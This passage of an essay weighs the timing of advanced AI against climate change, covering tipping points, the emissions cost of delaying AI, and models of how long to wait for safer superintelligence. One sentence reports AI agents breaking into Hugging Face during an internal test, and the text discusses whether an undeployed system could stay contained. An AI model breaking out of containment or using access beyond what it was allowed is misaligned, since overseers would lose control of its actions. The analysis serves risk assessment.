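| Part of the climate system | Threshold, best estimate and range | Time for the change to play out | World reaches the best estimate in about |
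|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1 to 2) | 10 years | 2030 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1 to 3) | 2,000 years, at least 500 | 2030 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2 to 6) | 100 years | 2110 |
| Atlantic circulation | 4°C (1.4 to 8) | 50 years | 2130 |

The reefs are the most urgent case. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lowered the estimate of their threshold to about 1.2°C of warming and concluded that they are already passing it, although some reef scientists think many corals will adapt. Losing the reefs would take food and storm protection from many coastal communities, but it would not threaten civilisation.

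The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by about three metres, and the world may be crossing the threshold for that collapse now. Most of the rise would come centuries after any plausible date for advanced AI. If a later generation could remove enough carbon dioxide to cool the planet within a few decades, it might still save much of the ice.

The Atlantic circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would make much of Europe far colder and drier. Farmers would have to change what they grow, and many homes and power networks would not cope with the winters. One much-debated analysis of sea temperatures, by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), puts the collapse around the middle of this century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, had medium confidence in 2021 that there would be no abrupt collapse before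 2100. Even an early collapse would take decades.

The Amazon makes much of its own rain, because trees release water that falls again further inland. When people clear or burn part of the forest, the trees downwind dry out, so deforestation can reduce how much warming the forest can withstand. Good Judgment's superforecasters expected almost 30 percent of the Amazon to become savannah by 2100. Losing the whole forest could add 0.1 to 0.2°C of global warming.

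So the most dangerous AI systems will probably arrive before the worst effects of these tipping points, though not necessarily before the world crosses them. But ordinary climate damage, such as heatwaves, fires and failed harvests, is already happening, and several of these events in one year could start a political crisis without any tipping point.

### What if AI comes early, or late?

If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and the worst climate damage comes after 2050, people will have to deal with AI first. There would be little reason to rush an unsafe system into use to prevent damage still decades away. Emissions would still matter, because an AI boom powered by fossil fuels could push the ice sheets past their thresholds before anyone used AI to clean up. Of the four combinations, this one fits most of the forecasts above, but not the panel's.

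The decision is much harder if both dangers come early. Suppose the Atlantic circulation begins to fail in the 2030s, just as companies offer governments the first AI systems that can outthink government scientists. Leaders would be under intense pressure to use any system that might help. Yet no AI could restart the current quickly, and new clean power stations would take years to build. AI could help most with adaptation, such as breeding hardier crops and planning where to insulate homes, and narrow tools could do a good part of that work.

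If advanced AI arrived late and climate damage came early, putting off emission cuts in the hope of an AI solution would turn out to be a terrible mistake. People would have to rely on climate policy, today's clean technology and narrow AI. Safety researchers would get extra decades to work, though perhaps in poorer and less stable countries. Governments could create the same situation by holding back an advanced AI that was otherwise ready, which is the outcome that people who want to build fast fear most.

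If both dangers come late, there is time to act in a sensible order. Their timing depends partly on what people do. The Atlantic and Amazon thresholds will stay out of reach for longer if emissions fall, and AI will come later if governments restrict it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

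Nobody knows which of the four scenarios we will get, but emission cuts and AI safety work are useful in all of them, and safety work is most urgent if advanced AI comes early. Bengio has said that climate change gave us decades to respond and that AI may not. If the AI Futures Project is right, a government that starts serious safety work in 2030 could be too late. Starting earlier would lose only some money if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2050.

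### How climate stress could make AI more dangerous

Climate damage could make AI safety harder to achieve by weakening the cooperation between rival governments that making AI safe across the world will take. A country dealing with failed harvests and a collapsing insurance market has less money for AI inspectors, and its leaders have less time to think about AI. If it also blames its neighbour for taking water from a shared river, it will be less inclined to believe that neighbour's promises about AI.

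Leaving the European Union took up much of the British government's energy for years. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would demand far more from all of Europe, for decades. If it happened during a race to build superintelligence, Europe might have little influence over the race.

Disasters can also bring governments together. Within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries including the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents. But Chernobyl was an accident with the same technology they were negotiating over. A drought doesn't show people the dangers of AI, and may persuade some of them that they need a powerful AI sooner.

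How much this matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in the early 2030s, tipping points will barely have begun to strain diplomacy, and most of the pressure will come from heat, floods and food prices. Flood defences, grain reserves and similar protections help within a few years, so people who worry mainly about AI have their own reason to support them. If advanced AI takes until 2050, the climate governments face when they negotiate will depend much more on how fast countries cut emissions now.

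## What does the climate lose if advanced AI comes later?

If governments hold advanced AI back until it is safer, the climate loses whatever emission cuts AI would have made in the meantime. We can roughly estimate that loss from current global emissions and an assumption about how much AI would cut them.

### Where emissions stand

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares the world's emissions with its climate targets. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the executive summary of the latest edition (October 2026), which estimates greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the estimate could be off by 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so nobody can tell whether emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percent, according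 to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but lower emissions from land, partly due to a milder wildfire year, offset the rise.

Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming, averaged over decades, will exceed 1.5°C. In the best outcome it still thinks possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45 percent by 2035, but the pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent.

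The gap between pledged and needed emissions cuts looks smaller than it did a year ago because UNEP now measures it against a weaker target. Earlier delays had put the old target out of reach. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who co-wrote UNEP's report on the gap, warns that the change is not progress.

The COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, then ended in November without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged the coming overshoot but did not mention fossil fuels. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and a larger group refused to sign without one. The collapse doesn't change UNEP's projections, because existing pledges still stand and a declaration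 wouldn't have cut emissions by itself. But it gives some support to Schmidt's view that the world is not organised to meet its goals.

### The arithmetic of delay

UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels add around 200 billion tonnes to the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. One year of emissions therefore adds about 40 billion tonnes and 0.02°C. If advanced AI cut those emissions by 10 percent, each year of delay would raise peak warming by a tenth of that, or 0.002°C.

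| Cut that AI would make | Extra carbon dioxide per year of delay | Extra warming, one year's delay | Extra warming, ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 billion tonnes | 0.002°C | 0.02°C |
| 30% | 12 billion tonnes | 0.006°C | 0.06°C |
| 100% | 40 billion tonnes | 0.02°C | 0.2°C |

The 10 percent row is already fairly optimistic, since it is close to the middle of the range that Stern and colleagues give for total savings from AI in 2035. Nobody has a well-founded estimate for advanced AI.

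The table is based on four assumptions: emissions would otherwise stay at today's level, the AI would make its full cut as soon as people deployed it, nothing else would have made the same cut, and the AI wouldn't raise emissions elsewhere. The table covers only carbon dioxide. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so delaying cuts to it causes less lasting warming.

These amounts are small compared with the warming that policy could prevent. Fully keeping climate promises would lead to 0.7°C less warming than current policies. A ten-year delay of an AI that would have cut emissions by 30 percent would add less than a tenth of that amount.

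### When is the loss larger?

The cut from a real breakthrough could grow beyond 10 percent. Suppose AI cuts emissions by 10 percent in its first year and by another 2 percentage points each year after that, reaching 60 percent after 25 years. If the AI arrives a year late, the world loses 10 points of cuts in the first year and 2 points in each of the next 25 years. The lost cuts add up to 60 percent of one year's emissions, or 0.012°C of warming.

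The warming added by a year's delay depends on how much AI eventually cuts emissions, and hardly at all on how much it cuts them at first. This supports the optimists, because delaying AI that achieves little in its first few years could still add significant warming. But even an AI that eventually ended all carbon dioxide emissions would prevent only 0.02°C of warming for each year it came sooner, unless emissions had risen in the meantime or it also removed carbon from the air. Delaying such an AI by ten years would add 0.2°C, about as much as the smallest overshoot UNEP still thinks possible.

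A small amount of extra warming could also do disproportionate damage if it pushed part of the climate system past a tipping point. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3°C, and warming peaks somewhere in that range. An extra 0.02°C then has about a 1.3 percent chance of pushing warming past the threshold, and an extra 0.06°C has a 4 percent chance. The extra warming would probably not cross the threshold, but even a 1.3 percent chance is a serious risk when the result could be three metres of sea-level rise, as in West Antarctica.

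### When is nothing lost?

The delay does not harm the climate if something else would have held up the emissions cuts anyway. If AI could design a better power line in 2032 but the government won't permit it until 2036, getting the design in 2035 instead doesn't delay the line. The same is true if narrow AI or an ordinary engineering team produces an equally good design first.

A legal limit on emissions can have a similar effect. Some governments issue a fixed number of permits to pollute and let companies trade them. If AI helps one factory cut its emissions, the factory can sell its spare permits to another, and total emissions stay the same. Getting AI sooner would save those companies money, but it would help the climate only if the government then issued fewer permits.

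The loss from delay also shrinks as other efforts reduce emissions. If emissions did fall 45 percent by 2035, an AI that removed a tenth of the remainder would prevent about half as much as the table shows.

If AI raises emissions under weak climate policy, as it does in the DICE-AI model, delaying it by a year leaves the world slightly cooler but also poorer.

### What could later AI repair?

People can reverse some warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes. That is about eight years of emissions, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Delaying AI by ten years would add 40 billion tonnes to the amount to be removed if AI would have cut emissions by 10 percent, and 120 billion tonnes if by 30 percent.

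Nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible. Spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, it would mean removing 6.4 billion tonnes a year, roughly 640,000 times what machines captured from the air in 2024. Trees are cheaper, but planting them could lower global temperatures by a tenth of a degree at most, according to *Limiting Overshoot*, a separate UNEP report from September 2026 (reported in Fortune, 2026). New forests may also compete with farms for land and may burn, as Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, points out in comments published by Eos.

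Advanced AI might help most with this kind of problem. UNEP's best scenario assumes that near-term carbon storage will grow roughly in line with current projects, so it largely excludes a sudden breakthrough. Removing the 4 billion tonnes that one year's delay would add would cost $2 trillion at $500 a tonne, but $200 billion if AI eventually brought the price down to $50.

Delaying advanced AI would harm the climate most if the AI turned out to be extremely good at clean energy. But an AI that good could probably also make carbon removal much cheaper, so it could later undo much of the warming caused by the delay. An AI too weak to help with removal probably wouldn't have cut emissions by much either.

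### What could it not repair?

Removing the carbon wouldn't bring back everything people lost while the planet was warmer. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) reports that, according to UNEP, many communities will face irreversible losses even if warming falls below 1.5°C again. The sea will keep rising, and vanished glaciers won't return within a human lifetime. A summary by JIRCAS, a Japanese research agency, also lists the loss of species, homes and livelihoods.

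Some losses fall between the two. Thawing permafrost (ground that normally stays frozen all year) releases carbon dioxide and methane. People could in principle remove these gases from the air, but they add to the total that has to be removed. People on low-lying islands can't wait long for that removal. Health Policy Watch reports a projection that 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. A family that leaves an island because salt has ruined its wells may not move back in 2100, even if the carbon has been removed by then.

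Deaths are the clearest irreversible loss. Bressler's estimates imply roughly 44 million heat deaths this century for each degree of warming between 2.4 and 4°C. At that rate, the table's 0.002°C corresponds to nearly 90,000 deaths, and its 0.06°C to about 2.6 million. These figures are probably too high for a world heading for 2.8°C, because heat deaths rise faster as it gets hotter and the extra warming from a delay would build up gradually. But they still show that a delay of several years could cause a great many deaths.

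The table also leaves out adaptation. Renewable Matter cites an estimate that four heatwaves in the summer of 2026 caused at least 35,000 excess deaths in Europe. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of them by finding people at risk and getting help to them, its absence led to at least 3,500 deaths that later AI cannot reverse. Much of that work needs only a decent forecast, a list of vulnerable residents and someone to check on them, so narrow AI and local governments could do a lot of it now.

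### Does hoping for a remedy weaken action now?

Mitigation deterrence means that people cut emissions less today because they expect a technical remedy later. A government that expects to remove carbon in 2060 may allow more emissions in 2030 and claim to be still on course. A power company may put off replacing a coal plant because it thinks something cheaper is coming. Voters may worry less. An oil company can encourage all of this, whether or not it believes in the remedy.

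Some waiting is sensible if the remedy arrives. The danger is that people will certainly emit the extra carbon while they wait but may not get the remedy.

The same worry came up at COP31, where opponents of the draft feared that countries would use carbon capture to justify producing more fossil fuel. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) similarly objected that *Limiting Overshoot* hardly mentions phasing out fossil fuels. UNEP did try to guard against that reading, and IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose scientists helped write the report, stresses that carbon removal must add to emission cuts, not replace them.

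Experiments on the public give mixed results. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai et al., 2017), 984 American adults read about different kinds of carbon removal. Those who read about removal in general or about machines that capture carbon from the air tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which lowered their support for cutting emissions. Reading about replanting forests did not have this effect.

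Learning about solar geoengineering seems to frighten people into doing more about emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to spend money on offsetting emissions. People who had just learned about geoengineering offset more than people who hadn't, apparently because the idea alarmed them. If the reaction depends on how pleasant the remedy sounds, AI might be more likely than geoengineering to deter action, since optimists say it will also cure diseases and make everyone richer.

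But governments and companies decide when to close coal plants, so effects on them could be much larger than any effect found in a survey of ordinary people. Researchers have mostly had to model these effects. In *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, Duncan McLaren (2020) estimated that three of them could together add as much as 1.4°C of warming: carbon removal that replaces emission cuts and then fails to appear; side effects such as using captured carbon dioxide to extract oil; and cuts that people skip because they imagine removal will make up for them. McLaren called the estimate preliminary, and it is an upper limit that rests on many judgments.

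*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant et al., 2021) gives a smaller number. In its energy and climate model, persistent mitigation deterrence pushed warming 0.2 to 0.3°C past the temperature goal, several times the extra warming from a ten-year delay of an AI that would have cut emissions by 30 percent.

No widely known study has measured this effect for AI. Schmidt's remark is consistent with it, but doesn't show that anyone burned more coal as a result. Technology companies are building gas plants for their data centres, but they need the electricity and would probably build the plants even if nobody claimed that AI would fix the climate. To show deterrence, a researcher would have to find a government or company that planned to cut emissions and then weakened the plan because it expected AI to help.

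If hope for AI discouraged other cuts and left emissions 10 percent higher than they would otherwise be for ten years, the extra warming would be 0.02°C. A ten-year delay to AI would cause the same extra warming if AI would have cut emissions by 10 percent. People who promote AI as the solution could therefore harm the climate as much as regulators would by delaying it.

### Why cut early if AI may help later?

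Early emissions cuts lower peak warming, so they prevent deaths and extinctions that no later technology can reverse. They also leave less carbon for advanced AI to help remove, and they are most of the world's protection against warming if that help never comes. Replacing a coal plant cleans the local air straight away, and building more batteries and solar panels makes the next ones cheaper.

A hypothetical example shows how confident someone would have to be in AI to justify waiting for it. Suppose an emissions cut costs $10 billion today. If AI succeeds, the same cut will cost $2 billion later. If AI fails, dealing with the carbon and the damage later will cost $30 billion. With a 50 percent chance of success, waiting costs $16 billion on average, so acting now is better. Waiting is better only if the chance of success is above about 71 percent. If failure cost less than $30 billion,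 that threshold would be lower.

Grant and colleagues found that the same logic holds in a much more detailed model. Even a 20 percent chance that carbon removal would fail justified cutting emissions by an extra 3 to 17 billion tonnes in 2030. The chance that advanced AI will fail to solve the climate problem is surely higher than 20 percent.

### The case for betting on AI

The best argument on the other side is that money invested now could remove far more carbon dioxide later if AI makes removal cheaper. Suppose a government could spend $500 today to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. If it invests the money at 5 percent instead, it will have about $1,040 in 15 years. If AI has lowered the price of removal to $50 a tonne by then, that will pay to remove about 21 tonnes. In the meantime, the tonne it could have avoided will cause 15 years of warming. Even if AI has only a modest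 chance of lowering the price that far, waiting looks like a good bet.

Schmidt's supporters can add that the choice between AI and emission cuts is only partly real. Governments aren't making the cuts they promised, so money spent on AI usually doesn't come out of the climate budget. Supporters can cite COP31 as a recent example.

The investment argument works for the most expensive cuts only if someone sets the money aside, which governments rarely do. A finance minister who saves $500 by cancelling a climate project will usually spend it on something else, and then nobody pays for the 21 tonnes. The argument also fails for cheap cuts. A new solar farm that already costs less than coal saves money today, so there is no reason to wait for AI to make it cheaper. And some expensive projects are demonstration plants that make a technology affordable, so postponing them could leave AI with fewer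 working designs to improve.

Climate policy has made some progress, so it is too gloomy to say that it has failed. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted a decade ago. Renewable power capacity has grown three times as fast as expected at the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). Schmidt is right that countries will miss the 1.5°C goal, but 2.8°C of warming is still much worse than 2.1°C, and measures that don't depend on advanced AI would close most of that gap.

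## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

If governments delayed advanced AI by a year, safety researchers would have another year to work, but people would spend that year exposed to dangers that a safe system might have removed, including climate change. Several researchers have tried to weigh the gain against the loss. Their answers range from no delay to many decades, mostly because they disagree about what counts as a loss.

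### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction that most of this work relies on in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Countries that keep nuclear weapons run some risk of nuclear war every year, so a century with the weapons is more dangerous than a decade. People face a transition risk only once, when a new technology arrives. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, disaster follows soon afterwards, and if it is safe, that danger has passed. (Bostrom calls this a step risk.)

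Waiting lets state risks build up, but it can shrink a transition risk if researchers use the time well. Climate change is mostly a state risk, though the danger per year rises as carbon dioxide accumulates. Advanced AI is a transition risk but also partly a state risk. In Gan's model of AI companies, some danger accumulates every month that a capable system is in use.

### A first estimate

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about 1 percentage point, while each year of waiting would add about 0.003 points of state risk (existential risk that accumulates over time). On those figures, a year's delay spent on alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

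The 0.003 comes from Ord's book. He gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He gives natural disasters and natural pandemics much lower chances. Together these risks come to about 0.3 percent a century, about a third of which is from climate change.

The estimates of AI risk, and of how quickly waiting would reduce it, are much less certain. McAleese put the risk at 50 percent if someone had built superintelligence in 2022. He reasoned that it might be 90 percent if nobody had worked on alignment, and that Ord's 10 percent already assumes a serious effort, so the true figure was probably in between. He then assumed that the risk would fall by 1 point a year, which amounts to guessing that alignment would take 50 years to solve. He calls both numbers very uncertain but thinks being right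 to within a factor of ten is enough. That is more than enough when waiting is weighed against state risk alone, because waiting would still reduce risk more than it added even if research were a hundred times less productive than he guessed.

Waiting has a smaller advantage when McAleese includes the risks from other new technologies. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen man-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other man-made dangers 1 in 50. If these risks are independent, together they come to about 8 percent, nearly as much as Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, over 25 times the state risk. Waiting is still better, but it wouldn't be if McAleese's guess about research were more than about 12 times too high. He also expects research to yield less as people solve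 the easier problems, so the yearly benefit of waiting could eventually fall below the yearly risk it adds.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk, the other dangerous technologies together carry 8 percent, and a safe superintelligence would protect people from all of them. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10 percent. If it comes last and is no safer, the total is about 17 percent. Delaying superintelligence until after all the others therefore lowers the total risk only if the delay cuts the risk from AI to about 2 percent or less.

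Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a strategy he calls differential technological development. A government following this strategy might fund AI safety research, disease detection and better grid software, and restrict highly capable general agents and the most dangerous biology experiments. People could then wait for safer AI without facing the other dangers in the meantime. McAleese admits that this would take a lot of coordination. Tools that design organisms would also be hard to classify as dangerous or protective, though most climate tools would be easy to classify.

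### When does waiting stop paying?

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together. Let d be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe that a safe superintelligence would prevent. Let p be the risk that launching the superintelligence causes a catastrophe itself, and suppose research reduces p at a steady rate k. If people launch after T years, humanity's chance of coming through is

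e^(−dT) × (1 − p(T))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. An extra year of waiting reduces the launch risk by about k × p. It costs about d × (1 − p), because a catastrophe during the wait only changes the outcome if the launch would have succeeded. The gain and the cost are equal when

p = d / (k + d)

While the risk from AI is above that level, waiting improves humanity's chances. Below it, waiting makes them worse.

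Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current value each year, while the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. (Ord's figures for risks other than AI add up to about 0.09 percent.) Waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk reaches about 1 percent, which takes 23 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 percent to nearly 97 percent.

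If climate change were the only other danger, the wait could be far longer. Ord's estimate of this risk is equivalent to 0.001 percent a year, which would justify waiting about 69 years. Good Judgment's higher estimate of 1 percent by 2100 would still justify waiting about 44 years. The table shows how changing one input in the main example affects the result.

| Change to the example | Launch once AI risk falls to | Best wait |
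|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23 years |
| AI risk starts at 1% | 1% | 5 weeks |
| AI risk starts at 50% | 1% | 39 years |
| Research cuts AI risk by 2% a year | 4.8% | 37 years |
| Research cuts AI risk by 50% a year | 0.2% | 8 years |
| Background risk is 1% a year | 9.1% | 1 year |
| Background risk is 0.001% a year | 0.01% | 69 years |

People who disagree about whether AI risk is 1 percent or 10 percent will therefore disagree about whether to wait weeks or decades, and earlier estimates of the risk can't show who is right. But the exact date matters less than the table suggests. In the main example, the chance of survival is 95.4 percent if AI is launched after ten years and 95.1 percent if it is launched after fifty. About four-fifths of the benefit comes in the first decade.

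How long it is worth waiting depends on k, and time alone doesn't make AI safer. If a pause also stopped safety research, k would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. A pause could even increase the danger. McAleese warns that if computer chips keep getting cheaper during a pause, many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence when development resumes, including some with no safety team.

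The formula also assumes that whoever launches the AI cares about all of humanity. A leader who fears defeat in a war may see a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything. That leader would launch the AI at a risk of 9 percent, while the rest of the world would want to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. Safety research that lowered the risk from 20 percent to 9 percent could then backfire, because the leader might stop waiting.

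A bigger omission for climate policy is that the formula counts only existential catastrophes, so a heatwave that kills 50,000 people does not change its result.

### Counting only people alive today

Counting deaths from ordinary causes can reverse the answer. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

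His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That would give people about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

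(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

That number applies only to a choice between now and never, but people can also wait. When Bostrom includes that option in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his results favor more caution. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research cuts it by 10 percent a year, his tables give a best wait of 9.4 years. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months, or 2.6 years for someone who discounts future years of life by 3 percent annually.

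These waits are still much shorter than the ones above. With an initial risk of 10 percent, launching at once is best in Bostrom's model, whereas the survival formula gave a wait of 23 years. The mathematics is almost the same in both, but the results differ because Bostrom's background risk is a person's ordinary chance of dying. That is about 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the chance of an existential catastrophe in the earlier example.

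### How much of this depends on curing ageing?

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's comparison would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent.

Now suppose that it did nothing for medicine but prevented every death from climate change, and that these were a share s of all deaths. The yearly death rate would fall from m to m × (1 − s), and life expectancy would rise from 1/m to 1/(m × (1 − s)). Launching would then be worthwhile only if

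(1 − x) / (1 − s) > 1

which means that x must be less than s. If climate change causes 1 percent of deaths, people should accept at most a 1 percent chance that the AI kills everyone.

Bressler's projections suggest that 1 percent is a reasonable order of magnitude. At today's rate, about 5 billion people will die over 80 years, and the 9 to 83 million heat deaths he projects would be 0.2 to 1.7 percent of those. He counts only heat deaths, so the true share could be higher. But heat mostly kills people who are already old or ill, and preventing such a death adds fewer than 40 years of life. AI also wouldn't prevent every climate death, since much of the warming has already happened.

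The next table shows the two ways of counting together. In every row, the risk from AI starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| What safe AI would prevent | Yearly risk it would remove | Launch once AI risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| For people alive now, nearly all deaths from ageing and disease | 2.4% | 19% | None |
| For people alive now, only climate deaths (if 1% of all deaths) | 0.025% | 0.2% | 39 years |
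| For humanity's survival, all existential risks except AI | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| For humanity's survival, only climate change | 0.001% | 0.01% | 69 years |

Even by Bostrom's way of counting, climate change gives people little reason to hurry. An argument for building superintelligence soon for the sake of the climate depends on what it might do for medicine.

The medical argument is hard to dismiss, though. Even if a safe superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of curing ageing, and otherwise would not lengthen anyone's life, the acceptable risk in a choice between building it now and never building it would still be about 77 percent, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When Bostrom accounts for this, the best waits become somewhat longer, but the general pattern stays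 the same.

Anti-ageing treatments might also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that such treatments will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then be about as bad for people as waiting less than 10 years is now. If narrow AI could produce these treatments, there would be much less reason to hurry.

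In his 2026 paper, Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations and says he may never write his analysis of them. This is a very large omission, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. In a 2003 paper, he found that if we count future people, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. He also says the 2026 paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

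### Where should the pause come?

Bostrom thinks waiting is more useful after advanced AI has been developed than before. Until then, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over, whereas afterward they can test the advanced system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects safety research to advance very fast for weeks or months, then fairly fast for perhaps a year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his examples, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

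A pause of this kind would also let people respond to what they learned. In one version of the model, researchers keep testing the system, and they launch sooner if it passes or wait longer if it fails. The tests Bostrom imagines can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Both risks would be far too high by the survival formula.

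The plan also depends on an undeployed system being fairly safe to study. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a much more capable system might not stay contained while researchers examined it. The burst of progress Bostrom expects is plausible, but his timetable works only if good enough containment is ready before the system exists.

For the climate, a late pause would cost little, since a year's wait would add at most about 0.02°C of warming.

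### How much risk is growth worth?

Besides longer lives and a stable climate, people expect AI to bring faster economic growth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same small chance of human extinction in every year it is used. A planner decides how long to run it. Bostrom notes in his review of this work that the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

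A simplified version shows why. Let g be the growth that AI adds each year, and r the yearly risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile while

g > r × v

As people get richer, they value extra income less and staying alive more, so v rises. Eventually the extra growth isn't worth the risk, and the planner switches the AI off.

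As a hypothetical example, suppose AI adds 8 percent a year to growth and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and v starts at 5. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, the planner runs the AI for about 37 years. Incomes rise twentyfold, and the total chance of extinction is 31 percent. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, the planner stops after five years even though the yearly risk is the same, and the total risk is about 5 percent.

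Climate damage would shorten the time the AI is worth running. In DICE-AI's fast-growth case, with weak climate policy, the damage cancels about a quarter of AI's benefit. If that loss reduced the extra growth in this example from 8 to 6 percent, the AI would be worth running for about 17 years instead of 37. A good carbon price would restore most of the difference, so people who want to use AI for longer have a reason to support one.

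If AI can also reduce death rates, the planner in Jones's model accepts much more risk, because a twentieth extra year of life may be worth almost as much as the first, whereas a twentieth car adds little. This reasoning is similar to Bostrom's and also assumes that AI will transform medicine.

Models like these are easy to get wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a 2024 forum post by Tom Houlden, extends Jones's work by letting the planner pause for safety research. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. The program had stopped at an answer that was better than similar answers but not the best overall. The corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases.

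### Can going faster be safer?

Economists have also argued that technological progress in general makes humanity safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin by assuming that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the technology people have. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen, however slowly technology advances. If it does eventually fall, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous stage.

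They add that poor societies need the income from risky technologies, while rich ones can afford to give some of it up for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do when countries develop. Faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress. A world that stayed at today's level forever would keep burning coal and keep its nuclear weapons, and it would eventually suffer a catastrophe. But the benefit of speed in the worked example is modest. Jumping ten years ahead, when the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, raises the chance of long-term survival from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent. If the jump itself carried a risk of just over 1 percent, the gain would disappear.

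The argument is difficult to apply to superintelligence because much of the danger comes from the transition itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, as in Jones's model, developing it sooner changes only when the danger occurs, and never developing it would avoid the risk altogether.

Their main result also requires everything to speed up together. If AI develops faster but safety rules keep improving at the same rate, acceleration can raise the total risk, and in one of their examples it makes catastrophe certain. Part of the disagreement about AI is over which of these cases applies. Bostrom expects more capable AI to help safety research, but new laws and treaties take about as long to negotiate as they ever did.

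Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments regulate risk well, and they say their work is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. They note that promoting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may be safer than speeding up or slowing down both. This is another example of differential technological development, which suits climate change better than general acceleration does because governments can build clean power faster without also building superintelligence faster.

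### Who may take the risk?

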